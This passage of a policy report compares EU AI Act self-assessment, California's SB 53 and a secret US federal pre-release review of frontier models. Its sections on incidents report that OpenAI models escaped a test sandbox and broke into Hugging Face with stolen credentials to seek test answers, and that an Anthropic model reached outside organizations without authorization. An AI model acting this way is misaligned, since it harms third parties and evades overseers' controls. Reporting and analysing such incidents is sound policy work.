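Many of the requirements are loose. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but sets no number. If the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 80% of the time, the provider has to judge whether that is good enough. The Massachusetts dry cleaners had much easier questions to answer, such as whether they checked for leaks every week, and still got some wrong.

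The provider also decides, at least at first, whether an update is a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night after an outbreak of respiratory disease. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. The provider has a financial reason to disagree, because reassessment is expensive.

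A provider can avoid some of these disputes by listing future changes in its original assessment, so that it can make them later without a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans work similarly, but the FDA reviews each plan, whereas the provider of a job-scoring tool would approve its own.

### Which systems need an outside check

Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside organization that a government has authorized to do this work:

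| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as scoring job applicants, exams or loan applications | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric uses, such as emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonized standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

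The triage chatbot would probably count as a medical device in the EU, and emergency triage is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the provider of a system in both groups to follow the product law's procedure. The chatbot would therefore probably need to be assessed by a notified body.

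Outside checks can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's procedures and paperwork, but the company hid the silicone from it. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

### Deciding that a system isn't high-risk

A provider can avoid most of these duties by concluding that its system isn't high-risk, even if the system is for a listed use such as hiring. Article 6(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, allows this for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished or only prepare material for a later assessment.

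A program that converts résumés into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption. One that ranks applicants wouldn't, because it evaluates people from their personal data. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* explains that this is profiling, which rules out the exemption entirely. A program that extracts each applicant's years of experience is harder to classify. The provider could call this preparation, but an employer might sort applicants by that number and read only the top 20 résumés.

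The Commission's draft guidelines would close some loopholes. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, says a provider couldn't split a ranking tool into several small models and exempt each one. A provider also couldn't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing invited high-risk uses. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

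A provider that exempts its system must write down its reasons before selling it, and national authorities can ask to see them. The provider must also register the system. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final Omnibus kept it and only reduced the information providers must submit.

Keeping the registration was a good decision because EU inspectors, unlike New York's officials, will have a list of the companies that claimed this exemption and could check a random sample. The list will still leave out companies that ignore the law or decide that their product has nothing to do with a listed use.

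The Omnibus also changed how the Act treats AI built into products. Such a system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the preamble now ties this to the purpose the provider gives the system. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count. This spares a lot of harmless software, but it makes the provider's description of its own product more important.

### Harmonized standards

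Providers can reduce the uncertainty about words like "appropriate" by following a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show that it doesn't.

How much this protects the public depends on what the standards contain. A standard for job-scoring tools could specify a test that an inspector can repeat and a score that the tool must reach. If it only required providers to choose a measure of accuracy and record the result, two companies could meet it with very different error rates.

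The standards are late. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council said that this delay, and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, had made compliance harder than expected. They postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in products, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to when the standards were ready, but the final law has fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the provider of a job-scoring tool will have to interpret the Act for itself, while the provider of an emotion-recognition system will need a notified body.

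The Omnibus makes standards more important for products as well. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonized standards, and the Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to the product. It also directs the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, so that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests and paperwork.

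Evidence on how well self-assessment works will take time to accumulate even after December 2027. Systems already on sale by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so the first inspections will provide little evidence about older systems.

### A trial of self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-assessment on software from an art installation in which a camera reads a viewer's face and the film changes in response. They rebuilt the software and assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organization.

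The first version picked the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time. Further testing showed that its average confidence was about 27%, barely more than the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions as equally likely. The existing documentation reported accuracy but didn't reveal the low confidence, so an inspector who read only the documentation would also have missed it.

Autischer and colleagues then improved the model and the training data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. They treat the higher confidence as a sign of reliability, but if 79% is the average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about 11 percentage points.

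They concluded that the improved system met the fairness criteria, although it was right for only 46% of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% in younger groups. They couldn't find more training data for older people, who weren't the installation's main audience. They said other uses would require a fix. This is sensible for an art installation, but the provider of a job-scoring tool could use similar reasoning to excuse poor results for applicants over 60. Under internal control, nobody would have to review that decision before the tool went on sale.

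The trial covers one small system and only two of the questionnaire's six areas, and Autischer and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't amount to legal compliance. Their system couldn't use the Act's internal control procedure today, because emotion recognition systems need assessment by a notified body until harmonized standards exist. Still, the trial suggests that self-assessment can help a provider that wants to find faults. It provides little evidence about companies with a launch date to meet, because the researchers had no product to sell.

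### How other CE-marked products have done

Manufacturers have declared their own products compliant with EU rules for decades, and inspectors have found many that did not comply. In December 2017, when the Commission proposed stricter enforcement, it reported that among inspected products, 58% of electronics, 47% of construction products, 40% of protective equipment and 32% of toys failed requirements on safety or consumer information.

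Electronics are probably the closest comparison, because their makers usually don't need an outside body to assess their products. Makers of some protective equipment, such as respirators, do. The failures also vary in seriousness, from a live wire that someone could touch to a missing address on the label.

National authorities generally inspect products they suspect are faulty. If inspectors were three times as likely to pick a faulty electronic product as a sound one, a failure rate of 58% among inspected products would mean that just under a third of all products were faulty. We don't know how selective the inspectors were, but even that rate would be worrying.

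A tool that scores job applicants will be harder to inspect than a toy. An inspector can buy a toy and pull on its eyes to see if they come off. To find out whether a scoring tool treats older applicants fairly, the inspector needs suitable test data and someone who can interpret the results. The Act lets authorities demand the technical file and, in some circumstances, the source code, but a country that has barely set up its authority may not have staff who can use them.

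### General-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't go through internal control. They must document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", mostly frontier models, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

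A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The report explains what the developer tested and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can release the model before the office reads or approves the report. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, can show in another way that they comply.

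The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, though the developer chooses them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

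The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission didn't ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

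The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers gave only cursory summaries or none. This suggests that compliance was poor during the first year, when the office couldn't impose fines, but we can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many companies the rule covers.

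The first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

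The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone by early December, four months after it gained the power to do so. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The office would have plenty of time to build a case, but a developer could release many new models before the office finished.

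It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. OpenAI's report gave the largest confirmed role to a research model that it used only internally. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models are exempt. The Act's preamble partly supports this, because it excludes purely internal use only where the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. If the lawyers who read the exemption broadly are right, requiring the AI Office to approve every release wouldn't solve this problem, because a model can break into another company's systems before its developer asks to release it.

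## Frontier models in the United States: publish and release, or wait for review

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer can release a frontier model before the AI Office has read its safety report. Similarly, under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, a developer publishes a report on its new model and can release the model the same day. In June 2026, the federal government instead set out to review the most capable models before release. It calls the review voluntary and hasn't published the rules, but it has also forced one developer to withdraw two models.

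### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Many of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version. A smaller developer's report can be brief, covering matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer also has to summarize how it assessed catastrophic risks, what it found and how far outside evaluators took part, though it could report that none did and still comply.

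The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. But the law doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model can be or specify which safeguards to use. Unlike a permit by rule, SB 53 leaves a large developer to write most of the conditions as well as judge whether it meets them.

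The law sets these deadlines:

| What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | By the model's release |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification (large developers) | Within 30 days |
| Report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
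| Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |

California's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large.

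### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the law began within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

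The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards it calls for when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

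OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in tests and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

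Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped public rankings for completing long tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI seems to have treated similar uncertainties about hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed the model might be dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule this out, but it concluded from imperfect tests that the model wasn't autonomous. It may have had stronger evidence about autonomy, but if it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

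SB 53 protects a developer that makes a false statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exception. The Attorney General could therefore accept that OpenAI believed its own reading and still argue that the company broke the law.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI by early December, ten months after the complaint. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied.

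The dispute also shows that a specific framework can expose the company that writes it to complaints. Critics could check GPT-5.3-Codex against OpenAI's framework because the framework tied specific safeguards to a level of risk. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Under SB 53, a developer can reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises, as long as it still covers the required topics.

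### An incident the law didn't cover

The state is supposed to learn from SB 53's incident reports when something goes wrong, but OpenAI didn't have to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off several models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. It kept them on a network whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages.

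The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, then broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model, and the second is loss of control over one. Both count only if someone is hurt or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that reaches the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

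KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute this, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. But breaking into another company isn't enough by itself, so the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

California therefore can't use these reports to count how often models escape. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries of the reports every year from 2027, but a developer that has ten escapes and no injuries might not have to report any of them. Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models internally, so some escapes may appear in the summaries of those assessments that they send the state. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

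OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work isn't finished. After the governor vetoed his earlier bill, Wiener had to soften SB 53 to overcome industry opposition.

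### How developers revise their frameworks

A large developer has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework. Suppose a framework requires outside testing for any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 65%. The developer could pay for the testing, or it could raise the threshold to 70%, publish the new framework with a justification and release the model without the testing. Read literally, the law may even let the developer release the model first, since the developer has 30 days to publish the change.

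Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how developers have changed their frameworks and how clearly they told readers. Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which came from seven of them. The method had three steps:

1. Match each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one, and list any new commitments. This produced 710 entries, some of them for the same commitment in successive revisions.
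2. Decide whether each commitment stayed the same, got stronger, got weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. A change was "material" if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how binding the promise was.
3. Read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Decide whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

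Developers published accounts for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly disclosed 140 of these (36%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the commitment or the general type of commitment but didn't explain what had changed. They didn't identify the remaining 118 (30%). They therefore failed to clearly disclose 64% of the changes, or 30% if a partial mention counts as disclosure. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

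Some of the changes matter for safety. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped this example and referred only to "historical rates", though DeepMind said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number, outsiders will find it harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

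Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Developers failed to disclose these changes clearly 70% of the time, compared with 52% for changes that strengthened a commitment. Developers may have wanted to hide bad news, or the people writing the announcements may have been more interested in what was new. Zhu's data can't show which.

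The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, about 48% of material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Both percentages give a minor reporting promise the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model, so we can't tell from them whether the frameworks became stricter overall.

### How far to trust the AI coders

Zhu relied heavily on AI to classify the changes. A Claude model did the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 others, changing one of the 45. The same model repeated the whole task three times, and fresh copies of it classified 249 disputed entries again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 entries.

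Those two models' ratings largely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but matched less well on how clearly developers had disclosed the changes. Agreement on disclosure was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a disclosure was clear or partial. In the sample, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

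The main results therefore don't seem to depend on which Claude model classified the changes. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. No human except Zhu classified the changes, and Zhu also wrote the instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. Zhu has released the materials, so other researchers could classify a sample by hand.

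The data also show no sign that SB 53 has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterward. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be due to chance or to which developers revised their frameworks.

SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change, but not to list what changed. A developer might comply by explaining that it had made its procedures more flexible to keep up with new research. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work and would take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

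### Carnegie's advice to California

The case for SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a think tank report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may be hurt if they wait. SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods because they have much of the expertise, and it requires them to publish evidence that lawmakers can use later.

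This is a reasonable argument for starting with publication. By Biber and Ruhl's test, frontier models are poor candidates for a general permit anyway. But publishing evidence helps only if the evidence is accurate and someone checks it.

California still has to decide how much checking to do. Ziosi and colleagues identify several early choices, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. One of them now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, both of which have a stake in these decisions.

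California should at least find it easier than New York City to tell whom its law covers. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, whereas thousands of employers might use hiring software. But developers don't always publish how much computing power they used. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

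SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the California law with New York's, the RAISE Act. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so a vague promise made in California could carry over to the other two.

### The federal offer of voluntary review

President Trump had resisted most AI regulation before he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The legal news site Mondaq attributes his change of position to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on a large scale.

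The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
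3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get the model before everyone else.

Early access is meant to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software would help both the bank and a thief, so the bank benefits from having it first. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order should keep the United States ahead in AI.

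The public could wait longer than 30 days for a model. The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have it before the public does. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials find a problem or haven't finished after 30 days.

The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

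### The withdrawals in June 2026

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, so Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that the government had never before used this authority to control access to a model. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing the government for information about the review, so it has a reason to emphasize how unusual the directive was.

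Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners that the government hasn't named. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1, 19 days after the directive. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this but issued no public order.

Anthropic couldn't have avoided the withdrawal by following the new review process, because it didn't exist yet. The agencies had until August 1 to design it, and in June they had no finished conditions, published or secret, for Anthropic to meet.

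The directive also put pressure on other developers to accept the voluntary review. A cautious developer would probably accept it, because a sudden withdrawal cuts off customers who already rely on the model, and Anthropic couldn't have known on June 12 that its withdrawal would last only 19 days. A developer counting only days might still prefer to risk a withdrawal, since a 30-day review takes longer.

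Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. This goes further than the public evidence clearly supports, because the government blocked one company's models and asked another to limit a release but hasn't said that every developer needs permission. Still, a developer may comply without a formal order if it believes that refusing would lead to one. A good test would be whether the government lets a developer that declined review release a highly capable closed model. No such case appears to be public.

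### The unpublished framework

The government finished a seven-page framework for the review by the beginning of August. It planned to show the document only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it with selected companies, and the others had to guess what it contained. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on September 10, and at the end of October the government refused to release it.

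Some details have leaked. Protect Democracy's memorandum cites reports that the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but that it doesn't clearly define "closed" or "advanced capabilities". During the 30-day review, the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a secure environment, restrict its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

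The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. This could encourage developers to release models openly to avoid review. If the reports are right, the government exempts the models it is least able to stop after release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer that publishes a model's files can't get the copies back.

According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy of the review framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework, and that the companies that have read it are large. A startup might spend months building a model and only then learn that it needs a secure facility for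 the review.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. In August, a federal judge ruled that earlier government actions against Anthropic, including a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling doesn't show that the June directive was improper. But if officials used the review to punish a company, outsiders would have no published standard to check the decision against.

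### The lawsuit over disclosure

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies and White House offices for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It sued on September 1. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release products (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

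Two businesspeople supported the request with sworn statements: *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) and *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Chavez, 2026). Rothrock runs a company that makes AI software for lawyers, and Chavez invests in AI companies. Protect Democracy argues that such businesses are making irreversible commitments without being able to see the rules that apply to them.

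The lawsuit has produced little so far. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

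Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government, in a letter of October 30, withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. They include the framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages in which the government told AI companies which partners could get early access to a model. The first message dates from June 25, so the government was clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

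The government withheld the records, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. No court appears to have ruled on these reasons yet.

Secrecy makes sense for some parts of the framework. If developers knew the questions on the hacking test, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of partners could show attackers where to find a powerful model. Neither reason explains why the government can't publish the parts that cover how to apply, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can challenge a decision. The executive order called for a classified test but didn't call for the framework itself to be classified. In August, a White House official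 suggested that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

### Conditions a developer can't read

California and the federal government differ on almost every point that matters to a developer planning a release:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal review |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Reportedly only closed models, above a classified level of hacking ability |
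| Who sets the conditions | Mostly the developer | Officials, in an unpublished document |
| Wait before public release | None | Up to 30 days, plus a trusted-partner stage with no stated limit |
| Consequence of not taking part | Civil penalties | None in the order, but the government has used export controls |
| What the public can read | The law, the framework and the transparency report | The executive order |

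Suppose a startup trains a closed model that is good at finding software flaws. The startup can tell from its own records whether SB 53 applies. The model isn't covered if training took 8 × 10²⁵ calculations, but if it took 2 × 10²⁶, the startup publishes a report and can release the model.

The startup can't do the same with the federal rules. If its model scored 70% on in-house hacking tests, the startup wouldn't know whether that exceeded the government's threshold. It also can't find out from any public document what evidence to prepare, how secure its computers must be or which findings would make officials object. So even if it met every condition, it couldn't honestly certify that it did.

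The order allows the startup to ask the government whether its model is covered, but the startup then has to wait for officials to decide about that particular model. A self-executing approval is supposed to avoid that wait. Companies that have read the framework can prepare better, although they may not know the classified threshold either. If they have to wait for officials to tell them that a release is acceptable, the review in practice works like agency sign-off for them too.

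## Which lessons carry over to AI

If the government published its conditions, the startup could check its model against them. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether passing should be enough to allow the model's release. Few people in the AI debate ask for self-executing approval by name. Most argue about whether developers should have to wait for an official's approval at all, but their reasons are directly relevant to self-executing rules.

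### The case for letting companies go ahead

The most obvious advantage of self-executing approval is speed. A company that knows the conditions can work toward them while it builds the product, then launch on the day it passes, without waiting for an official's decision that may never come. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) describes how General Motors asked NHTSA in January 2018 for an exemption for a driverless car. The agency took 15 months just to invite public comment, and it still hadn't decided when General Motors withdrew the request in 2020.

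The center is a think tank whose donors include companies on both sides of such debates. It wants agencies to set standards for what a vehicle must be able to do. For example, a manufacturer would have to show that its car can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, whether or not the car has a steering wheel. Self-executing approval needs standards like these because a company can test its own product against them.

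Published conditions also make planning easier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, not even the officials who run the federal review of frontier models, knows what a developer must do to get through it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about political favoritism. It expects that an agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough would punish companies the government dislikes, which is especially dangerous for a product that generates speech. Preset conditions would reduce this risk by leaving officials less to decide in each case, but officials could still choose a test that one company's model already passes. Cato doesn't ask for self-executing approval either. It wants Congress to write a process limited to significant risks, and concedes that even an FDA-style system would offer more due process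 than the current informal review.

Expertise is scarce too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block releases, but he accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. An agency with ten good engineers might do more by writing one careful test than by reading 100 applications.

Fruits and colleagues also argue from what economists call option value. A rule is hard to undo, and an agency that waits can write a better one after seeing how products behave. Their main example is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Launches still needed a license, but unless there was a serious incident, the FAA had to wait until 2023 to regulate how companies designed their spacecraft for passengers.

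The space tourism example is weaker than it looks because space tourists had to consent to the risks, whereas patients in a hospital attacked with an AI model wouldn't have. Option value can also favor delaying a release. If a release is harder to undo than a rule, a developer that waits keeps an option open too.

### The case for making them wait

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the "godfather of AI", wants an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) quotes him as saying that it takes about $1 billion of work to convince the FDA that a new drug is safe, and that AI should face at least that requirement. Few developers could afford it, which is one reason critics say strict rules favor large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people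 would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. He proposes that outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He says he favored only transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and that the risks have since become clear.

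Supporters of sign-off doubt that companies will test for the right things. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, cites a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people before the FDA retrieved the rest.

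Under the proposal, a developer would need permission to start training a model and again to release it. Permission to train would depend on the developer's schedule, its security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing the release.

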